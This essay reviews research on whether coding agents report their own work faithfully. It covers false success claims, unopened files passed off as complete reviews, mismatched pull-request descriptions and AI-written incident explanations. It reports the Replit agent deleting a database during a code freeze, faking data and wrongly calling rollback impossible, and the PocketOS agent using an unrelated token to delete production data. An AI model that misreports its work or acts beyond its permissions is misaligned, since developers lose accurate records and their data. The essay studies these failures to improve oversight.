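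The tests and the push in this case were real, so a reviewer who searched the log for them would have found both and might have stopped there. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to compare the push's destination with the branch the pull request tracked.

In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result in the log was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new build had not yet started. If the fix had been meant to close a security hole, the developer would have wrongly believed the hole was closed.

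A correct result doesn't guarantee an accurate account. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 verdicts on coding work were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts.

The log can also be incomplete. The agent can't edit it, but it chooses the commands, and a command can keep the most important lines out of the log. One agent ran a code checker but filtered the output down to a summary line containing the words "No fixes applied". It then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear even when there are problems.

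A log also does little to expose a misunderstanding that affects both the code and the report. One agent, trying to repair a database with missing tables, added steps to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The log showed the edits, but the agent's routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The developer found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Someone could have found the fault by reading the code closely, but not by comparing the report with the log.

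### How common they are

To estimate how often agents make unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions, because the admitted cases include only claims that a developer noticed and the agent conceded. They took one report from each session where they could. One author checked the reports against the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the judgments. Of the 435 reports that qualified, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The margin of error for the 37.24% figure is about 4.5 percentage points.

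The detection results in the same paper imply that a smaller share of individual claims were unfaithful, about 484 of 2,356, or one in five. A typical report is therefore mostly true statements, which may make the false one harder to notice.

Many of these claims did little damage. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a button for loading more items, which the developer would see on first opening the page. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis by the research organization Transluce, used a much stricter standard and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone into production. This is compatible with the 37% figure, since a report can contain an unfaithful claim without meeting that standard.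 The 37% is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to read reports carefully, and the 1.8% to a company estimating how often reports conceal something serious.

One of Transluce's severe cases is also a case of unperformed reasoning. An agent was supposed to interview a developer about design choices and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all 16 questions. The agent made up a choice each time, then saved a file of "Implementation Decisions" that the developer had never made. The developer noticed and asked where the answers had come from, but another agent reading the file would have had no reason to question them.

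In the challenged cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting an unfaithful claim took developers an average of 4.3 further turns (median three), and agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) responding and running commands. The researchers left out the time before each of the developer's messages, so these figures don't include the developer's own reading and testing. About 40% of the developers' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the software still not working.

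### A detector that did better

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool that uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the conversation and log, and returns a verdict with the evidence. It looks for problems in the four categories, for example by checking whether a test result comes from the version of the code that the agent delivered. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

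| | FaithDetector | Same model, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (average over faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

FaithDetector caught about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain question caught 289 and raised 78. In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent installed software and reported that this had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, but the detector flagged it because the log contained no check that the file existed.

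This is much better than the result for the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich discarded, though the two tests used different models and different claims. It may also somewhat overstate how well FaithDetector performs, because the same team wrote the categories, annotated the reports and built the tool. The team acknowledges that the annotations and the tool could share errors. A test against annotations by people who had never seen the categories would show how much of the improvement comes from agreement with the team's own standard.

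### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that developers had raised themselves. They analyzed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass rejected nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

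The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, usually by claiming success too early. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 22.58% can't be compared directly with the 37.24%, which is a share of reports.

The two studies can still be compared roughly by session. Misreporting accounts for about 3,640 episodes, or fewer than 18 per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues took one report from each session and found an unfaithful claim in 37 of every 100. The sessions and methods differ, but the gap suggests that developers let many unfaithful claims pass, either because they don't notice them or don't mind.

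Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users for *Babysitting AI Agents* and found that they considered the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice. This gives some reason to worry about the first explanation. In the same paper, agents misreporting their own actions made up 10.3% of 6,623 failures that people described on Reddit.

Tang and colleagues found that, in episodes with a visible outcome, agents corrected themselves without prompting only 3% of the time, and the developer had to object first 91% of the time. These figures cover every kind of problem, and most episodes had no visible outcome.

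Misreporting also made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, even as complaints overall became rarer. This may not mean that agents became less honest. Misreporting is more common among complaints about command-line agents than about agents inside code editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the same period. Within each group the share still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. Complaints about faulty code also fell as a share of the total, which raises the share of everything else.

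These studies are not fully independent because they share data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Transluce all used SWE-chat, which also supplied 28% of Tang's sessions. Yang and colleagues found their admitted cases by starting from 1,221 episodes that Tang's team had labeled. If SWE-chat's volunteers use agents in unusual ways, or if its missing sessions would have changed the results, all four studies could be skewed for the same reason. They are good evidence that unfaithful reports are common in SWE-chat, but weaker evidence about agents' reports on private code, such as a bank's.

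### Agents that claimed to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran their own sessions instead of relying on SWE-chat. They gave agents five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. Each task required the agent to look at every file, and the files together were short enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions did not encourage lying, and they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

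The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, in 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's commands. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't opened. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see what incomplete reviews would miss.

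| Result | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it had left files unopened. Across models, this rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

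Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't opened every file missed even more, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files. A false claim of completeness makes other people less likely to find the defects an agent missed, though it doesn't cause the agent to miss them.

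The researchers also tested whether it helps to split the work among subagents, which each take part of the task. In another 1,200 runs with six models, they required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. Subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, agents that used subagents were no more likely to disclose this in their reports, and Claude models were less likely to. One possible reason is that the main agent writes its report from the subagents' summaries, so it may not know which files they skipped.

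These rates probably don't apply to everyday coding. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against that model. But an agent that reads half the files in a long security audit and reports that it read them all is a problem even if it behaves well on small jobs.

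### Short reports and misleading ones

The 9.4% figure doesn't by itself show that agents' reports are poor, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, and nobody would read it, so even a perfect report on a long session would omit most of what the agent did.

Brevity doesn't excuse an unsupported claim, because an accurate statement is often just as short. One agent tested a plug-in in isolation for 19 milliseconds, using a stand-in for the real program, and assured the developer that it would start normally. It froze on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the 19-millisecond test with the stand-in and added that nobody had yet checked startup in the real program. That report would have taken two short sentences and told the developer what to do next.

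A reasonable test for an omission is whether the missing fact would change what the reader does. A developer doesn't need to know about 30 file searches, but if the report omits that the agent never ran the tests, she may merge code she would otherwise have tested. By this standard, the agents in Smyth's study that didn't mention unopened files were misleading, even when every sentence they wrote was true. The user had asked how they scoped the review, and they could have answered in one line.

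The omission measure can't separate these cases because it gives the same weight to omitting a file search and omitting a failed test. A better measure would take the facts a developer needs before accepting the work, such as which checks ran after the last edit, and count how many the report gets right.

Two studies come close to this. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined whether agents that marked their work as verified had run a relevant check after their final change. With the usual setup, 22 of 510 runs (4%) were marked as verified without such a check, compared with 32 of 510 (6%) with a new system for deciding when to stop. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are much lower than the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, as expected, because the study looked for only one kind. An AI assistant did the reviewing, so the figures are somewhat uncertain.

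*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In several of the false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer with little time can mostly believe admissions of failure and should spend that time checking claims of success.

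An agent can write a misleading report without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with the log without judging what the agent intended. Transluce's test is whether a reasonable user would get a false impression that the agent could have corrected. An agent that reported passing tests may have reasonably expected them to pass and reported this as if it had observed it, but that explanation wouldn't help the developer who merged the code.

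Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. If the people or programs that grade an agent's work can't tell a completed job from a mere claim of completion, they will reward both, and the claim takes less work to produce. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and said it had reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth's tests were still misleading.

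## Pull-request descriptions written by coding agents

A coding agent's report to the developer using it matters mostly for the next hour or so. If the developer wants to add the agent's work to a shared project, she or the agent must also describe it to people who weren't in the session. That description can stay with the code for as long as anyone uses it.

### Where programmers look for reasons

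Programmers save their work in steps called *commits*. Each commit stores the changed lines, known as the *diff*, and a message. To add commits to a shared project, a contributor opens a pull request with a title and a prose description. The project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes in, read the description and the diff, then merge the request or close it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two main purposes for this review, finding defects and spreading knowledge of the code.

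The same texts help people understand puzzling code years later. Suppose a programmer at the online shop finds an old line that rounds the tax on the whole invoice. She can look up the commit that added it in the project's history and read the message. If she learns that the accountant asked for the line after an audit, she should leave it alone, but if the message is only "fix rounding", she has to guess why the line is there. A security auditor who finds a line that skips a password check has the same problem. The line could be a mistake, a deliberate exception or an attack, and the person who wrote it may have left long ago.

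A pull request is easier to check than a police report or a clinical note because the project keeps the code next to the description, where anyone can compare the two.

### Scoring 23,247 descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, made this comparison for 23,247 closed pull requests that five agents had written for popular public projects. They gave each request a score from 0 to 1:

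*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code that changed. The file-type score is high if the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, did change. The task-type score depends on whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues flagged any pull request that scored below 0.61.

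Suppose the shop's agent opens a pull request labeled as a bug fix, and the description mentions only new tests for the tax rounding. The diff contains no test files. With invented scores of 0.8 for scope, 0 for file types and 1 for task type, the weighted total is 0.24 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.54, which is low enough to flag the request. Now suppose the description had also mentioned the tax file, which did change, and had earned half credit for file types. The total would be 0.74 and the request would pass, even though the tests would still be missing.

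The weights also make some faults hard to catch. A one-line description of an enormous change could get 0 for scope and still pass with 0.70 if the other two scores were perfect. And the score doesn't test whether the description is true. An agent could get full marks for writing that the code rounds the total when it actually rounds each line.

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%, with a twentyfold spread between agents.

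| Agent | Requests | Flagged | Flagged requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Claude Code had only two flagged pull requests, so its figures mean little. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, and all of these products have changed a lot since then.

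Two annotators sorted 432 pull requests with a partial or complete mismatch into eight types, based on what was wrong with the description. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that the agent had never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Copilot accounts for much of the first figure, since 74.0% of its mismatched requests described changes it had never made. For Cursor and Devin, the most common fault was leaving out significant changes.

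### Why the true rate is probably higher

Gong and colleagues tested their score on 600 pull requests that two of them had labeled by hand. Of the requests it flagged, 74.2% were clear mismatches (precision), and it flagged 54.8% of all the clear mismatches (recall). These rates imply that the 600 requests contained 42 clear mismatches, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, and that it also raised eight false alarms.

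If the score also catches 54.8% of mismatches in the full collection, the true mismatch rate is about 2.4%. But it may catch a smaller share there, because the researchers chose the 600 requests to cover the range of scores, and flagged requests were about three times as common among them as in the full collection. If the 19 misses among the 569 unflagged requests are typical of all unflagged requests, the true rate is about 4.6%.

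Both estimates count only clear mismatches. Gong and colleagues treated partly accurate descriptions as accurate for this purpose, so a stricter reader would get a higher figure, as with medical notes. The 37% that Yang and colleagues found for work reports isn't comparable with these estimates, because they counted any report that contained even one unfaithful claim. Many of those claims were about things like test runs, which a diff doesn't show.

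### Agents compared with people

Agents' descriptions generally match the code about as well as people's do. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used language models to convert each description and its diff into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Agents' descriptions averaged 0.936 and people's 0.929 with one model, and 0.825 and 0.782 with another. Human pull requests usually touched more files, which may have made them harder to describe.

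These measures mostly show that a description is about the right subject. "Rounds the total" and "rounds each line" would both score as close to a diff about tax rounding, though only one can be true. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method for finding mismatches, it flagged 60% of all requests, and only 8% of the flagged requests in the hand-labeled sample were real mismatches. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out every request that maintainers rejected, which probably removed many of the worst descriptions from both groups.

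In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents were better at describing single commits and people were slightly better at summarizing whole pull requests. For single commits, they had a program write a message from the diff and measured how closely the real message resembled it. The median was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For whole pull requests, people scored 0.88 and agents 0.86.

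The whole-request measure compares the description with the commit messages, not the code. An agent that misunderstood the tax rule could make the same mistake in both and still score very well.

All three studies used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, so any peculiarities in it would affect all three. Still, the studies give no reason to think that agents are generally worse than people at describing what they changed.

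### Do reviewers notice?

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This difference would be good news for oversight if it came from reviewers spotting false descriptions and rejecting those requests.

But most of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests. Maintainers accepted eight of those. Excluding Copilot's requests, they accepted 107 of 172 flagged requests (62%) and about 82% of unflagged ones, a much smaller gap.

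Many of Copilot's flagged requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, and to look for a "WIP" (work in progress) label or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent lists the changes it plans to make and then stops, its description will be wrong and there will be nothing worth merging. A maintainer would close that request whether or not she had read the description.

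Flagged requests also drew fewer reviews (0.42 per request, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64). A reviewer who caught an agent inventing changes would often say so, so unfinished work is more likely to explain most of the gap. Gong and colleagues found that flagged requests did worse even after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the amount of code. Adjusting for these should account for some of the empty requests, but it can't distinguish a half-finished change from a finished one with a bad description.

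An experiment could settle this by giving reviewers the same code with either an accurate or an inaccurate description. But the 115 flagged requests that maintainers accepted matter more to a later reviewer. If the score is as precise for these as it was in the test, about 85 of them have clearly wrong descriptions, which are now part of their projects' histories.

### What changed, and why

A reader can check a description's claims about the code against the diff, but the diff seldom shows why anyone wanted the change. If an agent writes "round the total, as state rules require", the reader can see from the code that the total is rounded, but not whether state rules require it or whether anybody looked them up.

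*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) divides the reasons for a change into its goal, the need behind it and the alternatives considered. In the shop, the goal is correct tax on invoices, and the need might be that the accountant found customers were paying too much. An alternative might be to leave the code alone and refund the difference. A later programmer is least able to work out the need and the alternatives for herself.

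Descriptions of code changes often leave out the reason for the change. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 commits in which developers adapted skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for AI agents. The commit messages gave a goal in 76.2% of cases and mentioned a problem in 45.1%, but only 15.2% explained why the change was necessary. Of the kinds of change the messages mentioned, 59.8% did not appear in the code. Agents and people probably each wrote some of these messages, and there seems to be no similar count for agent-written messages alone.

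*Lore* (2026), a proposal for more informative commit messages, argues that an agent's message typically summarizes the diff. Such a summary misleads nobody, but it adds almost nothing for a reader who already has the diff.

It is worse for a message to give a convincing reason that nobody had. Some tools ask a language model to infer the reason for a change from the diff. A model can nearly always produce one, so the stated reason is no better as evidence than the automatic "considered and ruled out" in a clinician's note. Other tools also give the model the discussion that led to the change. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale* finds the sentences that support each reason before summarizing them, so a reader can check the summary against them.

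A coding agent can often explain a change better from the developer's request than from the diff, because the request may contain the real reason for it. If the developer typed "the accountant says we're overcharging people", the agent could quote her in the commit message. The quote would take one line and would preserve a person's own statement of the need, made before the agent had done anything.

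### How the Linux kernel assigns responsibility

The Linux kernel's maintainers can't watch contributors work, so they hold a person responsible for each change. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line to a commit, because the line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces these rules to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable.

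The rules originally also required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI agent and model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a change that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave companies free advertising. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting changes. According to another message on the kernel mailing list, 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2 had the line, about 5% of the total, and a rule everybody ignores is "less than useful".

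The share had risen to about 10% in Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer, had pointed out in the July discussion that nobody could enforce it because contributors could deny using AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the line in July as already useful, but by October he supported removing it. The rules no longer include it.

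So many lines were missing that a reader could infer very little about AI involvement from a commit without one. If half of all commits involved AI (an invented figure) and 10% of all commits carried the line, then 44% of the commits without it also involved AI. In *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, Constantin (2026) suggested that the line could show whether AI was behind an unusually large test version. At these rates of compliance, counting the lines could have given only a minimum for the number of commits that involved AI.

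Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their changes. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, maintainers agreed to move this information to the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. This suits someone deciding how to review a change. One participant in the debate wrote "I don't care about stats" and wanted to know only how to review the patch. But the cover letter isn't part of the permanent changelog, and LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. An auditor might still find the letter in the mailing list's archives, with more effort.

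Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that developers should understand their code and that the tools they use don't matter. Understanding is a reasonable test for accepting a change, since a maintainer can question the contributor. The test helps less ten years later, when the contributor may be unreachable and the reader wants to know whether a person or a model supplied the reason given in the message.

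The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about AI-generated content in cover letters and changelogs, and gives an AI-written changelog as an example. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, it suggests including them, which would preserve the developer's own words. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, and maintainers may reject work from those who can't.

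Agents are writing more of the Linux kernel's records. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) reports that the project also uses AI to review changes and to write and edit commit messages, and that several models check each change for fabrications. Posch adds that most open-source projects have instead banned or heavily restricted AI contributions.

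Under the kernel's rules, an AI assistant that fixes a bug should write a detailed message describing the problem and the solution. The rules also recommend that the assistant fix the bug in the same session in which it found it, because its earlier reasoning is still available. This probably produces better fixes, but it can also carry a wrong diagnosis into both the fix and the message.

The rules partly guard against this by requiring the assistant to try to write a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, and to say so if it couldn't write one or couldn't test the fix. Anyone with the reproducer can run it on the old and new code without relying on the message. This works well for a crash, because the kernel either crashes or doesn't, but it would work badly for the shop's tax rule, because an agent that had the rule wrong would write a test with the same mistake.

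## Incident reports written by AI

An *incident report* records what broke, when, whom it affected and how the service was restored. In a *post-incident review*, also called a postmortem, a team looks for the conditions that contributed to the failure and decides what to change. A reader who doubts a pull-request description can look at the code, but the evidence needed to check an account of a failure may be gone, because the failure destroyed it or because people changed things while restoring the service.

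Suppose a coding agent changes a setting and an online shop's checkout stops working for an hour. Recording only that the agent changed a setting would be accurate but not very helpful. A useful review would also cover why the agent could change that setting without approval and why nobody noticed for 40 minutes, since the answers would lead to different repairs.

In two well-known incidents, the agent that did the damage also supplied an explanation of it.

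### Replit and the database that came back

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than a week building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit, and posted about it daily. On July 17, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and was "lying about our unit test". The next day he reported that it had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data.

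The agent's account changed during the conversation. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes an early message suggesting that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". Lemkin then pressed it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and wrote that it had run a database command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, and that it had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked it to score the damage out of 100, it gave 95.

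This story doesn't explain why the database would have appeared empty before the command ran. Something else may have emptied it, or the earlier queries may have failed for an unrelated reason. The command history and the database log could settle this, but The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, presumably after someone checked the company's logs. The deletion is therefore well supported, but the only evidence that the agent panicked is its own statement. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to "determine exactly what happened".

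The agent also told Lemkin, with complete confidence, that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's documentation already stated that rollbacks included database changes. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes Masad as saying that the agent gave the wrong answer because it didn't have access to the right internal documents.

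Restoring the database showed that recovery was possible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the agent's false claim to the contrary delayed it. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged what the agent told him if he had known more about AI. SaaStr later recommended that companies verify their recovery procedures without relying on information from an AI system.

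The right answer has also changed since then. Replit's *Data recovery* now explains that rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database, which has a separate recovery method. An agent that repeated the first half of the 2025 claim today, that a rollback couldn't restore the database, would be right, but the user could still recover the data with the separate method.

### The PocketOS confession

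PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the database along with the backups that Crane could see. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, then spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

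When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". But the confession contains several kinds of statement that need different evidence.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm it | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation | Crane agrees |
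| It hadn't read Railway's documentation first | The execution log | A reviewer with the log could check |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning saved before the command, at best | The confession can't establish it |
| It broke a rule against destructive commands | The text of the rule | The rule it quoted covers only git, a tool for managing code |
| The deletion was irreversible | Railway's backups | False |

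Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make that option obvious. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, though the deletion made backups look unavailable on screen. Railway recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to the older route.

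The confession mentions none of these design problems, and the agent could not have known about some of them. A team that based its review on the confession would have concluded that the agent should follow its rules. Crane had already configured the agent with explicit safety rules, so the obvious remedy of adding another may not be enough. The 48-hour delay will help even if the next agent ignores all its instructions.

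Railway had a reputation to protect and used the same post to promote its tools for agents, but Crane could check whether the data had been restored, and any customer can test the delay. Abdelwahab knew much less about why the agent sent the command. According to the post, the agent had decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. Railway's systems would have received the command without the agent's reasoning, so this explanation probably came from Crane's post. If so, both accounts of the agent's reasoning have the same source.

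AI-written summaries can preserve mistakes of this kind. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries marked as AI-generated. The summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent deleted "all backups" and caused significant data loss. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss in the text explaining its classification. Both companies got their data back. The OECD may have published the PocketOS entry before the recovery. The AI Incident Database, which has a named human editor, also lists significant data loss at Replit. But a researcher who estimated the harm from these entries alone would overstate it.

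### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the software sends the model the conversation so far, usually including the commands and their results, with the question at the end. The model then writes a reply that fits this text. It has no stored reason to look up unless the software saved reasoning from before the action.

The wording of the question can therefore shape the answer. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent only had to agree. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that pressing a model for admissions also affects what it does next, because its earlier messages influence its later ones. A model that has just described itself as incompetent may then act that way. This is an engineer's argument, not an experiment, but it is a good reason to investigate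 before scolding. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* raises a different worry, that such a forceful confession would make its writer suspect the user had made the mistake.

One way to test an agent's explanation of its actions is to give the log to a different model and ask it to explain the same actions. If the second model gives much the same explanation, the agent's own account adds nothing to the log. Researchers use the term *privileged access* for knowledge a model has about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

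Models sometimes seem to have it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reports correlated with the weights the models actually used (0.54 and 0.50). Models without the training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

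A correlation of 0.54 is evidence of self-knowledge, but it accounts for only 29% of the variation. The trained models may also have learned a fact about their preferences without observing their own decisions. That would help them describe a habit, but not a one-time action such as a strange deletion.

Another approach is to insert a concept directly into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found with this method that models could report accurately on their own states, but did so inconsistently. Models did worse when Song and colleagues asked them to predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. They were no more accurate than when predicting other models' temperatures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes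 that models can have privileged access to their own states for some tasks under favorable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, stating that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. The experiments with trained weights and planted concepts make that claim look too strong. But they don't help Crane much, because they used controlled tasks where the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and nobody knows the right answer for the PocketOS agent.

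Reasoning written before an action is better evidence because the outcome can't have influenced it, but it can still mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the false premise that people aren't changing the climate, and its final answer barely changed. Ignoring a false premise is good behavior in a way, but it also means the written premise didn't produce the answer.

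People invent reasons too, as Nisbett and Wilson found, but an investigator can interview several witnesses separately and see where their accounts differ. Asking the same model five times is a poor substitute, because every answer would come from the same training and the same log. An agent's explanation is most useful as a list of things to check. For example, if an agent writes "I didn't read the documentation", a reviewer can search the log to see whether it opened the documentation.

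### How often AI finds the cause

Most incidents are much more routine than these two, and the AI system that writes the report usually didn't cause the incident. Engineers discuss the problem in a chat channel while monitoring software records alerts. Incident-management tools can use these messages and alerts to produce a timeline, a probable cause, a draft review and tickets (entries in a team's list of work) for the repairs.

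Some tools also write fixes. Railway's own assistant can diagnose a failed deployment and open a pull request to fix it, according to Abdelwahab. As in the Linux kernel, a wrong diagnosis could end up in both the fix and its description.

AI has become much better at finding the causes of failures, though scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11% of 335 real failures in OpenRCA, an earlier benchmark. It also describes a system that raised agents' accuracy at locating faults from about 35% to 64% by making them follow written operating procedures.

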